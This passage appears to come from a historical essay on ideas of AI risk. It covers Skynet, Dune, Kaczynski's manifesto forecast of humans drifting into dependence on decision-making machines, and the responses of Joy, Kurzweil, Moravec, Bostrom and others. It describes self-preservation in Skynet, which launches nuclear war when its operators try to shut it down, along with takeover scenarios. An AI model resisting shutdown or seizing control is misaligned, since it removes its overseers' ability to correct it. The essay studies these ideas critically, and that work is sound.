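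Clarke credits both men by name in the novel, in which "Minsky and Good" showed in the 1980s how neural networks could grow automatically under any learning program, much as a human brain develops. The details of any such artificial brain would be millions of times too complex for people to understand. Good really expected something close to this, predicting in his 1965 paper that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

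The researchers therefore influenced how HAL's mind works, at least in the novel. There is no evidence that either of them suggested why HAL kills. Minsky said in another Web of Stories recording that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine.

### What Skynet was afraid of

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future, Kyle Reese, says that people connected a new defence computer, Skynet, to everything and trusted it to run it all. It became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war, and its machines hunted the survivors.

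The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives a different cause for Skynet's attack, and it is the one many people remember. Skynet learns at great speed and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It fights back by firing its missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

Skynet comes closer to malice than Colossus or HAL, because it sets out to kill people, while they pursue other goals and treat people as obstacles. Even so, Reese's account is also consistent with a badly specified goal. A defence computer exists to identify and destroy threats. Skynet's operators could threaten it, and if nobody had told it to exclude them, it might have targeted them by applying its instructions consistently. The sequel makes this reading more plausible, since the operators are about to attack Skynet.

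Neither film gives enough detail to settle the matter, and the rest of the story discourages viewers from asking about it. Skynet's machines put people in extermination camps, which makes it look like an enemy that hates humanity rather than a program with a faulty definition. The Terminator itself is only a weapon that Skynet sends back in time. AI safety researchers later complained of seeing its metal skeleton above articles about their work.

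In Reese's account, people gave Skynet control of their weapons before it had formed any view of humanity. Its uprising, like the Robots' in *R.U.R.*, succeeds because of earlier decisions that seemed useful to the people who made them.

### The Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set some ten thousand years after humanity fought a war over thinking machines and got rid of them. Herbert says little about this war, the Butlerian Jihad. The book's glossary, quoted by Sci Phi Journal, calls it a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and gives dates for it that span 93 years. The crusade's chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

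Sci Phi Journal traces the name of the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune*, to Samuel Butler. The events support this, since Butler's Erewhonians also destroy their machines after a long civil war. But the reasons differ. The Erewhonian treatise warns that machines will become the masters. In the opening chapter of *Dune*, an old woman of a powerful religious order tells the young hero that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, and that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

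On her account the machines may have done exactly what their owners wanted, and the owners wanted to rule. The machines had neither malice nor a faulty goal. Thirty years later Kaczynski would describe the same danger from a small elite, and neither Wiener's careful statement of purpose nor Good's docile machine would guard against it. In the later prequels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, the revolt is against a computer that rules over enslaved humans, which is closer to Skynet, but in Herbert's own novel the only enslavers she mentions are men.

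Herbert also gives the ban a better chance of lasting than Butler did. The Erewhonians relied on a mountain range to keep out industrial neighbours, whereas in *Dune* the prohibition has become scripture throughout the inhabited universe, so a ruler who breaks it has to fear everyone else. The ban has not made people free, since an emperor and a few noble families govern, and some of them keep slaves. Those who need a computer employ a Mentat, a human trained to do the calculations.

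## Kaczynski's critique and its forecast of intelligent machines, 1971 to 1995

Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. He killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer rental shop in Sacramento; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive in New Jersey; and Gilbert Murray, who headed a timber industry association in California. In June 1993 he severely injured David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, whose right hand and eye never fully recovered.

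In June 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his manifesto, and threatened to kill again if none did. The Washington Post published it on 19 September at the request of the Attorney General, Janet Reno, and the FBI, as The New York Times reported that day. Kaczynski's brother recognised the style and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski at his cabin in Montana in April 1996. He died in prison in 2023.

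At Kaczynski's trial, his lawyers blamed the bombings on mental illness and the prosecutors blamed them on hatred and a wish for revenge. Neither side wanted to treat them as the result of his ideas. The prosecutors quoted a journal entry of April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge". Fleming (2024), who examined copies of the papers that agents took from the cabin, points out in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* that Kaczynski named the "scientific and bureaucratic establishment" as the object of that revenge in the same entry. Fleming concludes that the motive was both personal and political. This seems right, since a private grudge would not explain why Kaczynski attacked scientists and executives he had never met.

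### A need that machines could remove

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski writes as "we", on behalf of a group called FC that had no other members. The manifesto has about 35,000 words in 232 numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 171 to 177 contain his forecast of intelligent machines and of what would follow if nobody managed to build them. The forecast relies on his earlier claims about human needs and how technology spreads.

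Kaczynski holds that people need to have goals, to make an effort to reach them, and to succeed at least some of the time. Most people also need autonomy, which means working on their own initiative or in a group small enough for each member to matter. He calls this the power process. He argues that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first, but then become bored and perhaps clinically depressed. Underhill has this problem at the end of Jack Williamson's story, when the humanoids have left him nothing to do.

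Kaczynski divides human drives into those that people can satisfy with almost no effort, those they can satisfy only with serious effort, and those they cannot satisfy however hard they try. Only the second kind gives people what he calls the power process, and he thinks industrial society leaves too little of it. He argues that getting food and shelter now takes little more than turning up for work and obeying, while security is beyond individuals' control because it depends on strangers who run nuclear plants or decide how much pesticide to allow in food.

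People make up for this with what he calls surrogate activities, goals they adopt mainly to have something to work towards. His example is Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who never had to earn a living and became a distinguished marine biologist. To identify a surrogate activity, Kaczynski asks whether a person would still miss the goal if getting the necessities of life took most of his energy and was varied and interesting work. He is fairly sure that Hirohito would not have missed marine biology, but he thinks most people would miss sex and love.

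Kaczynski defends this theory by arguing against other explanations for modern unhappiness. He doubts that crowding is the main cause, because a few pre-industrial cities were very crowded and their inhabitants do not seem to have suffered in the same way. He also doubts that the main cause is rapid change or the breakdown of communities, because Americans on the nineteenth-century frontier experienced both and were still optimistic. He thinks they coped because they were making the changes themselves. This approach is sensible, but it requires some measure of how common depression was in ancient cities or on the frontier, and he has only impressions.

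His claim that surrogate activities rarely satisfy people is weaker. His evidence is that a scientist who solves one problem moves straight on to the next. But a hunter who has eaten must also hunt again in a few days, and Kaczynski does not conclude from this that hunting is unsatisfying.

### How an option becomes compulsory

Kaczynski uses "the technological system" to mean industrial society as one interdependent whole that adapts people to its needs. He argues that nobody can keep the good parts and discard the rest, because modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy. He grants that the system satisfies many human needs, but thinks it does so only because it could not function if everyone starved or rebelled. Nobody has to intend any of this, since a small-business owner often has to adopt a new technology to stay competitive, just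 as Butler's mill owner had to buy new looms.

In paragraph 127 Kaczynski uses the car to explain how people lose a freedom that nobody set out to take from them, through individual choices that may each have been reasonable. A man on foot could once go where he pleased at his own pace. The first cars didn't restrict him, since nobody had to buy one, and those who did could travel faster and farther. As cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them, so drivers needed licences, tests and insurance, and walkers had to wait at traffic lights. Meanwhile, cities changed until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their work and the shops. They then had to drive or take public transport, which Kaczynski thought gave them even less control over their movements than driving did.

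Kaczynski concludes that a technology that begins as an option "does not necessarily REMAIN optional." The example supports this modest claim. He then goes much further, claiming that technological progress within a given society can never go backwards, and that laws can only delay it because every legal barrier eventually breaks down.

Some cities have kept more of the choice open than his account suggests. Many people in Dutch towns get about by bicycle, partly because their governments built for cycling. Technology doesn't always advance, either. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003 and replaced them with nothing faster. But nobody had rearranged a city around Concorde, so it was easy to give up. Kaczynski's argument works best for technologies that other people have already organised their lives around, which would include a machine that made most of a society's decisions.

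### Ellul, Morris and Seligman

Kaczynski took most of this theory from three academics: the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes an earlier study in which Fleming identified them.

Kaczynski got the idea of technology as a single, self-sustaining system that nobody controls from Ellul. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul used the word "technique" for all methods that people choose for their efficiency, including propaganda, management and machinery.

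Morris, in *The Human Zoo* (1969), compared people in cities to zoo animals, which get food and shelter without effort but have to live in unnatural surroundings with too much spare time. His "survival-substitute activities" became Kaczynski's "surrogate activities".

Seligman contributed the idea of learned helplessness. In his experiments, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not stop often failed to escape later shocks, even when they easily could have. Kaczynski's concept of the power process combined Seligman's work on what happens when effort brings no reward with Morris's account of what happens when rewards come without effort.

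Fleming relies on Kaczynski's own notes, drafts and letters, which are much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between texts. For example, Moen (2019) remarks in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Sigmund Freud had raised very similar worries in *Civilization and Its Discontents*, but nothing in the archive suggests that Kaczynski had read Freud.

The archive is also evidence against a common view of Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse like-minded environmental extremists. Fleming finds that only one of the manifesto's core concepts, "wild nature", came from an environmentalist source. Kaczynski had not heard of the radical group Earth First! until about 1987, well into his bombing campaign.

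Ellul's influence may have been smaller than the borrowing suggests. Kaczynski said in 1998 that he had been delighted with *The Technological Society* because it expressed ideas he already held. The two men corresponded, but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023). Evidently, one can accept Ellul's analysis without accepting Kaczynski's conclusions.

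### Machines that make the decisions

Kaczynski begins the forecast in paragraph 171 by supposing that industrial society has survived its present troubles and runs smoothly. In the next paragraph he supposes that computer scientists have built machines that can do everything better than people can. Vast, organised systems of machines would then presumably do all the work, and people might either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

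Kaczynski takes up the first case in paragraph 173. He says nobody can guess how such machines would behave, so he doesn't predict what they would do with people, only how they would come to be in charge. He anticipates the objection that people would not be so stupid as to let machines rule them, and answers that he is predicting neither a deliberate surrender by people nor a deliberate takeover by machines.

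Kaczynski denies both that machines would seize power and that people would knowingly give it to them, which rules out most of the earlier plots. Čapek's Radius and Skynet seize power, and in *Colossus* the American government knowingly gives a computer control of its missiles. In Kaczynski's account, nobody decides that machines should rule. People hand over one decision after another because the machines get better results, until people can neither make the decisions themselves nor safely turn the machines off.

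Forster had described a similar drift into dependence, but his Machine breaks down. The drift is harder to resist in Kaczynski's account because the machines work, and each success is a reason to hand over the next decision. Checking that a machine decides well before relying on it is normally a sensible precaution, but here it would not prevent the drift and might speed it up.

However, Kaczynski does not show that people who could not do without the machines would have to accept all of the machines' decisions. A patient may depend entirely on doctors and still reject one doctor's advice and ask another. Similarly, people who could not run an economy themselves might still be able to tell whether it was working well for them, and to replace one system of machines with another. To rule this out, Kaczynski would have to show that people could no longer judge the results, or that no independent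 alternative would be left. Either could easily happen, but he does not argue for either.

Critics on the anarchist left thought Kaczynski was describing the present. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, a 1996 article in the Detroit newspaper Fifth Estate, Fulano quoted his line about being unable to switch the machines off and replied that people already depended on them. Kaczynski gave some evidence for this in paragraph 167, where he wrote that the world's population could no longer feed itself without advanced technology, so a sudden breakdown would kill many people.

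People already depended on technology in 1995, but they still made the decisions. Most could not live without electricity, but engineers understood the grid and could run it and argue about how to change it. Paragraph 173 adds that even experts could lose that ability.

### Owners who no longer need anyone

In paragraph 174 Kaczynski supposes that humans keep control of the machines. Ordinary people might still control their own cars and personal computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems, as he says it already does. The elite would now have better techniques for managing the masses, however, and would no longer need their work.

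A ruthless elite may then kill everyone else, while a humane one may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to reduce births until the rest of humanity dies out. Births also stop in *R.U.R.*, though nobody there plans it.

If the elite consists of "soft-hearted liberals", Kaczynski writes, it may decide to look after everyone. It will meet people's physical needs, raise their children in psychologically hygienic conditions and find each of them a wholesome hobby. Anyone who becomes dissatisfied will undergo "treatment". Since life will have no purpose, the elite will have to engineer people so that they no longer need the power process, or can satisfy that need with something harmless. Kaczynski concedes that these people may be happy, but he says they will not be free and will have sunk to the status of domestic animals.

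Kaczynski is right that people would lose their bargaining power if nobody needed their work. But their uselessness alone would not give the powerful a reason to kill them. Rich countries support millions of pensioners who do no paid work, partly because pensioners vote and partly because other people care about them. So the fate of ordinary people would depend heavily on whether they kept their votes and property once their labour lost its value. Kaczynski does not consider this, probably because he had already dismissed voting. He argues that when a decision affects a million people, each of them has on average a one-millionth share in making it.

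Most readers would surely prefer the shepherds to the other two elites, but Kaczynski regards all three as disasters because of his theory of needs. If people can find real satisfaction in music, science or sport without struggling for food, the elite would not have to alter anyone's mind, and life under the shepherds would be much less horrifying. It would still be dangerous, because people would depend for everything on the continued goodwill of an elite that did not need them.

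### Surplus workers, and the jobs that did not disappear

Kaczynski also considers what will happen if computer scientists fail to develop AI. In paragraph 175, machines still take over more of the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers, which he thought was already happening. Those who keep their jobs will need ever more training and will have to be more reliable and docile, "like cells of a giant organism". Their work will become so specialised that it loses touch with the real world. Society may encourage them to compete for prestige and power, but very few will reach the top.

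Paragraph 176 combines these possibilities. Machines might do the important work while people keep busy with service jobs such as shining one another's shoes, driving one another in taxis and waiting on one another's tables. Kaczynski calls this a contemptible way for humanity to end up. He expects that people with such pointless work would turn to drugs, crime, cults or hate groups unless somebody engineered them to accept it.

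In paragraph 177 Kaczynski says that other outcomes are possible, but that he can imagine no plausible one that is any more palatable. If the system lasts another 40 to 100 years, he expects individuals to depend more than ever on large organisations and to have minds and bodies shaped in good part by engineering. He thinks genetic engineering will probably have changed human beings beyond recognition within a few centuries.

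Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, answered the economic part of this forecast in 2023. It noted that Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* made a similar prediction in the same year as the manifesto. The accelerating unemployment both men expected had not arrived 28 years later, and more people had jobs than at any time in history.

The number of people in work is a poor measure because it tends to rise with the population, but the unemployment rate supports the same conclusion. The US rate was between 5 and 6 percent in 1995 and below 4 percent in 2023. This is good evidence against Kaczynski's claim in paragraph 175 that the surplus of workers was already growing.

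Kaczynski's best reply would be that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. The share of American men between 25 and 54 who were neither working nor looking for work rose from about 8 percent in 1995 to about 11 percent in 2023. That increase is small compared with what he predicted, and economists disagree about how much of it technology caused.

The objection is much weaker against the rest of the forecast. Paragraphs 172 to 174 concern machines that do everything better than people, and no such machines existed between 1995 and 2023. In the past, workers who lost one kind of job to a machine could move to another kind that machines did badly. Machines that did everything better would, by definition, leave no such jobs, so past employment figures cannot show what would happen. People might still prefer and pay for a human waiter or musician, but Kaczynski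 allowed for that in his paragraph on services. He complained there that the work would be pointless, which employment figures cannot refute.

Pessimists Archive also argued that AI might free people from monotonous work, and that strict regulation would make it more likely that a few people would control the most powerful AI systems. The second point is a serious argument against some kinds of regulation, but not against Kaczynski's position, because he thought regulation was useless and wanted to destroy the whole industrial system.

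### Moen's objections

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen agrees with Kaczynski that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a new technology, and that technological progress is an arms race in which those who hold back lose ground. But he thinks Kaczynski moves from these worries to his conclusions only by relying on ethical standards that Kaczynski never states or defends.

Moen's first complaint is that Kaczynski counts only the harms of technology. Average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks to vaccines, antibiotics, sewers, fertilisers and the like. The complaint is slightly unfair, since Kaczynski mentions longer lives in his first paragraph, but he gives them almost no weight. He could reply that a long life without freedom or purpose is worth less than a short one with both, and he says something close to this in paragraph 168.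 That may be a reasonable choice for a man to make about his own life, but it is harder to defend on behalf of children, roughly half of whom died before adulthood in pre-industrial societies.

Moen also finds a double standard in how Kaczynski judges misfortune. Kaczynski admits that primitive people were powerless against disease, but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people today could not be equally stoical about pollution or bureaucracy. The best answer is that people resent a harm more when somebody has imposed it on them, and Kaczynski is writing about how people feel. But feelings are only part of how well a life goes, and a child who dies of smallpox loses just as much whether or not anyone is to blame.

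The same bias appears when Kaczynski admits that Americans are legally free to go and live in the wild, as he had done himself. He replies that this opportunity loses its value because society grants it. As Moen observes, industrial society cannot win on such terms. Kaczynski's own experience offered a better reply. In an interview after his arrest, he recalled hiking in 1983 to his favourite place, two days from his cabin, and finding a road through the middle of it. If roads and visitors keep spreading, the choice to live in the wild may disappear, much as the choice to walk to work did.

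Moen's most important objection to the forecast is that Kaczynski allows a technological society only two futures, in which humanity either dies out or lives like the drugged and contented population of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Moen finds no argument for excluding other futures, and thinks Kaczynski's certainty fits badly with his belief that no society can predict its own development.

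The manifesto contains the same tension. In paragraph 173 Kaczynski says that nobody can guess how independent machines would behave, but in paragraph 177 he says he can imagine no plausible outcome better than the ones he has described. If he cannot guess what the machines would do, he cannot rule out that they would treat people well and leave them a good deal of freedom.

In Kaczynski's defence, a general tendency is sometimes predictable when the details are not. Nobody can predict which gamblers will lose money in a casino tonight, but the casino will almost certainly make a profit. Kaczynski could make the same argument about freedom in a technological society, but he would need a mechanism as reliable as the casino's odds. The car example shows that people can lose a freedom in this way, but not that they must keep losing more until none is left. He tried to supply a stronger mechanism,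 based on competition, in a 2016 book.

His remedy would also do enormous harm. He wanted revolutionaries to bring down industrial society in every country at about the same time, and he accepted that many people would die if it collapsed suddenly. He argued that a later collapse would be worse, as the Erewhonian treatise had argued before him. That justifies revolution only if a collapse is coming anyway or if survival under the system would be as bad, and he established neither. Moen suspects that Kaczynski did not need to believe his revolution would succeed. Since he saw almost nothing good in industrial society and little that was really bad in life without it, he thought people had nothing to lose by trying.

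These objections defeat the call for revolution, but they do not refute paragraph 173. Someone who values modern medicine and abhors Kaczynski's crimes could still think that people might gradually hand their decisions to machines and then be unable to take them back.

### Whether Kaczynski had read Butler or Čapek

Kaczynski's forecast has much in common with *Erewhon*, including the pressure of competition and a population that cannot live without its machines. Pessimists Archive suggests that he may have borrowed the comparison with domestic animals from Butler's letter of 1863, but gives no evidence for this. Kaczynski names neither Butler nor Čapek in the manifesto, and neither is among the sources Fleming identifies. He exclaims "Holy robots!" in paragraph 195, while mocking Americans who feared Japanese competition, but by 1995 people could use the word without knowing that it came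 from Čapek.

The FBI took 257 of Kaczynski's books from his cabin. After his conviction he sued for their return, attaching an eight-page list of titles that Skeptical Bureaucrat's *Unabomber's Reading List* (2008) reproduces. LibraryThing's *Member Kaczynski_Library* catalogues 271 books from the cabin and labels only 20 as fiction. These lists are of limited use, because owning a book doesn't prove he had read it before writing the manifesto, and he had also used the libraries of three universities and the public library in Lincoln, Montana.

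The evidence is better for Joseph Conrad and Aldous Huxley. Kaczynski's favourite novel was Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, and Fleming says he identified with its anarchists, apparently without noticing that Conrad was satirising them. He names Huxley's *Brave New World* in paragraph 170, just before the forecast begins.

Kaczynski's comparison of people to domestic animals can probably be explained without Butler's influence. Kaczynski certainly drew on Morris, who had compared city dwellers to animals in a zoo. His comparison also differs from Butler's, because in Butler's letter machines keep people as people keep horses and dogs, whereas in Kaczynski's paragraph 174 the keepers are other human beings.

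## How Kurzweil and Joy brought the forecast to technologists, 1998 to 2004

Kaczynski's forecast reached technologists through a mostly optimistic book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Ray Kurzweil published in January 1999. Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built the first reading machine for the blind, predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and that people would merge with them and become nearly immortal. Critics had complained that his first book neglected the dangers of technology, so he decided to discuss those dangers in this one, as he recalled in a discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002).

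Under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", Kurzweil printed the manifesto's paragraphs on machines that can do everything better than people. Readers had to turn the page to find out that Kaczynski had written them. The extract stops before the weaker paragraphs about unemployment and leaves out the call for revolution. Kurzweil answered that Kaczynski described real dangers but offered no way out of them, since there are too many people and too little nature left to return to.

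### Joy and the unsigned passage

Bill Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil spoke at the same conference. In the hotel bar afterwards, Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought such talk was science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the book in preprint, and the unsigned passage troubled him more than anything else in it.

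Joy began testing the passage on his friends, handing them the book to read and watching their faces as they discovered the author. He doesn't report how they reacted, so the test is no evidence that the argument is sound, but it made them judge the reasoning before they knew whose it was. The Roots of Progress' *Quote quiz answer* describes a later version of the test, with only the word "machines" changed to "AI".

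Joy took care to judge Kaczynski's argument separately from the man. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but said he saw some merit in the reasoning "in this single passage". This was reasonable, since the strength of an argument depends on its premises and logic, regardless of who wrote it.

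When Feral House published *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, its publisher's note quoted Joy as someone who had expressed regard for them. The note dropped his sentence about murder and insanity and replaced "this single passage" with "Kaczynski's writing", so that Joy seemed to be recommending all of it.

### What Joy took from Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy quoted Kaczynski at length but used little of his argument. He read the passage as a case of unintended consequences and compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which had bred resistant bacteria. But the problem with overusing antibiotics is that they stop working, while Kaczynski described people coming to depend on machines because they keep working. Joy came closest to this idea when he wrote that small, individually sensible advances add up to great power and great danger. He did not discuss how people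 might lose the ability to make their own decisions, and he said nothing more about the elite.

Joy found another account of how machines could drive humans extinct in *Robot* (1999), by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge rose between the continents, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

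In Moravec's forecast, high prices alone are enough to wipe people out, whereas Kaczynski's depends on a ruthless elite deciding to get rid of everyone else. Moravec's argument requires robots, or companies run by robots, to own property and spend money for their own purposes, which governments could forbid. He thought taxes on robot industries might let people live in luxury, perhaps for a long while, but he still expected robots to succeed humanity in the end.

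Joy also consulted Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose knowledge he respected above anyone else's. Hillis said that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes, much as the complacent people in Butler's *Erewhon* had said. He may well have been right about how people would feel, but people can get used to things that are bad for them. Kaczynski argued that nobody objects in time because the change is gradual.

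Joy had grown up with Asimov's *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*, but by his own account he became anxious only when an inventor he respected told him that intelligent robots were close. He wondered why the robot disasters of science fiction had not worried him earlier, and he blamed people's habit of accepting each new breakthrough as routine. He also quoted George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history named after Butler's letter of 1863, so he knew the older argument at least indirectly.

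### Things that copy themselves

Most of Joy's article concerns self-copying technology, a danger that Kaczynski's passage does not mention. Joy grouped together genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) because all three might produce machines or organisms that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one such machine or organism could become many. In the worst case, which specialists called "gray goo", tiny machines would multiply until they had consumed every living thing.

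Joy saw two further differences between the new technologies and nuclear weapons. Building an atomic bomb required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could use them to cause mass destruction. The second difference was that governments had developed nuclear weapons largely for military use, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He pointed out that nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.

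All of this fits an engineered virus very well. It fits robots less well, because a lone fanatic could not make the advanced chips they need, and a population of robots would have to control mines and factories before it could reproduce unaided. Joy thought copying inside a computer network could at worst disable a machine or take down a service. He seems not to have considered that an intelligent program would be as easy to copy as any other file.

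Joy's predictions also varied in accuracy. He thought molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

Joy imagined a lone destroyer much like Kaczynski. He recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he added. The article therefore presents Kaczynski both as someone who gave a warning and as an example of the danger.

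### What relinquishment would require

Joy first considered two ways to escape the danger. People could leave the Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and the emigrants might take their problems with them. Or they could build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Joy feared that such a system might itself attack the biosphere. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

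This would require inspectors to check commercial laboratories and online activity on an unprecedented scale, and Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. Countries would also have to avoid an arms race, which Joy considered perhaps the greatest risk because arms races are so hard to stop.

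Joy offered biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had given them up unilaterally, and an international convention had banned them in 1972. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Giving up a weapon is also easier than giving up research that companies expect to profit from and patients hope will cure them. Joy acknowledged the commercial difficulty but did not solve it.

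Joy also didn't say exactly what people should give up. He hoped that humanity would know once it had agreed on what it wanted, but such agreement would be hard to reach.

Joy's proposal of relinquishment is also incompatible with Kaczynski's view that nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the bad. Joy hoped to keep most modern technology and stop a few lines of research by agreement. Although he publicised the forecast, he rejected the reasoning that had led Kaczynski to call for revolution.

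### The replies

By Kurzweil's count, Joy's article had prompted about ten thousand others by 2002. He thought it caused a stir because Joy, like the financier George Soros when he criticized capitalism, was attacking something he had helped to build. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also raised his worries on CNN and at several Aspen Institute forums.

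Kurzweil agreed with Joy about much of the danger. According to Joy, Kurzweil, though a famous optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) said that he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies but rejected his remedy, relinquishment. He was replying to the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who also rejected relinquishment but doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines, let alone self-replicating ones. Kurzweil thought this doubt was shortsighted because machines were already getting smarter.

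In other writings of the period and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that broad relinquishment would deny treatment to millions of sick people and require a totalitarian government to enforce it. He also argued that it would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrow bans, such as one on machines able to replicate in the wild, and wanted more work on defences. He cited computer viruses as an encouraging example, since defenders had kept them under reasonable control.

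His point about enforcement is a serious problem for Joy. The comparison with computer viruses is much less convincing, because defenders learn from each virus attack and repair the damage, but Joy feared accidents that would leave nobody to repair anything.

George Gilder, who had hosted the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, wrote a reply to Joy with Richard Vigilante in *The American Spectator* in 2001. They objected that Joy was giving the political left a new reason to put technology and business under government control. That is a fair objection to inspections on the scale Joy proposed, but it is irrelevant to whether somebody could build a plague.

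John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision, saying he could see the technology coming but not the governments, courts, protest movements and markets that would slow or redirect it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had since brought the industry almost to a halt. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

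Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, taking the first step on a path and treating the rest as trivial. They said Joy did this when he leapt from a peptide that can copy itself to a species of robots. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), quotes the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out yet, but called what remained "difficulties of detail".

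Their nuclear example is less comforting than they suggest, because protest and regulation had not kept governments from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Public opposition worked against reactors, which customers could do without, but did much less against weapons that governments thought their rivals would build. Joy had compared the new technologies with the weapons. The public also turned against reactors partly because it had seen accidents, and an accident with something that copies itself might not leave time to reconsider.

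Later progress has undercut Brown and Duguid's doubts about robots. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. Programs that learn from examples now hold fluent conversations and write software. But this doesn't refute their main argument that societies respond to technology, which didn't depend on technology staying weak.

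They ended by thanking Joy for the warning. Thomas Malthus had predicted famine and H. G. Wells had predicted that technology would crush society, and they thought both men had helped prevent these outcomes by alarming people into action. They offered little evidence for this. But if they were right, Joy's article was one of the social forces they had accused him of overlooking.

### Who cited whom

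The philosopher Nick Bostrom named existential risk and gave it an influential definition. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he thanks Joy for discussions and cites him once, in a note saying that the controversy over the *Wired* article had drawn attention to some of these dangers. His 104 references include Kurzweil's book and three works by Moravec, but nothing by Kaczynski. Bostrom had very probably seen Kaczynski's passage, since Kurzweil and Joy had both printed it, but he doesn't discuss the drift into dependence that it describes.

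His own example of a machine catastrophe was closer to Wiener's bottle factory. Somebody asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for this. He thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human intelligence would exterminate people in a conventional war.

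Bostrom also disagreed with Joy about what to do. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, so he proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, with defences before weapons. He wanted superintelligence early because it could advise people on the other dangers. This plan has the same weakness as I. J. Good's proposal for a docile machine, because people would already have to be able to trust the machine's advice. Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster included a permanent halt to technological progress, so relinquishment could go too far even if it kept everyone alive.

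Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. In a talk printed by the New Statesman (2014), he recalled that he had put a question mark after the title and his publisher had deleted it. Like Joy, Rees feared that one person could cause a catastrophe. In a lecture reported in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), he said that a global village would have its "global village idiots", and that just one might be too many. When asked in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* why he had written the book, he said he had been giving talks on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment for many years. His concern therefore did not begin with Joy's article, though the article may have contributed to his thinking.

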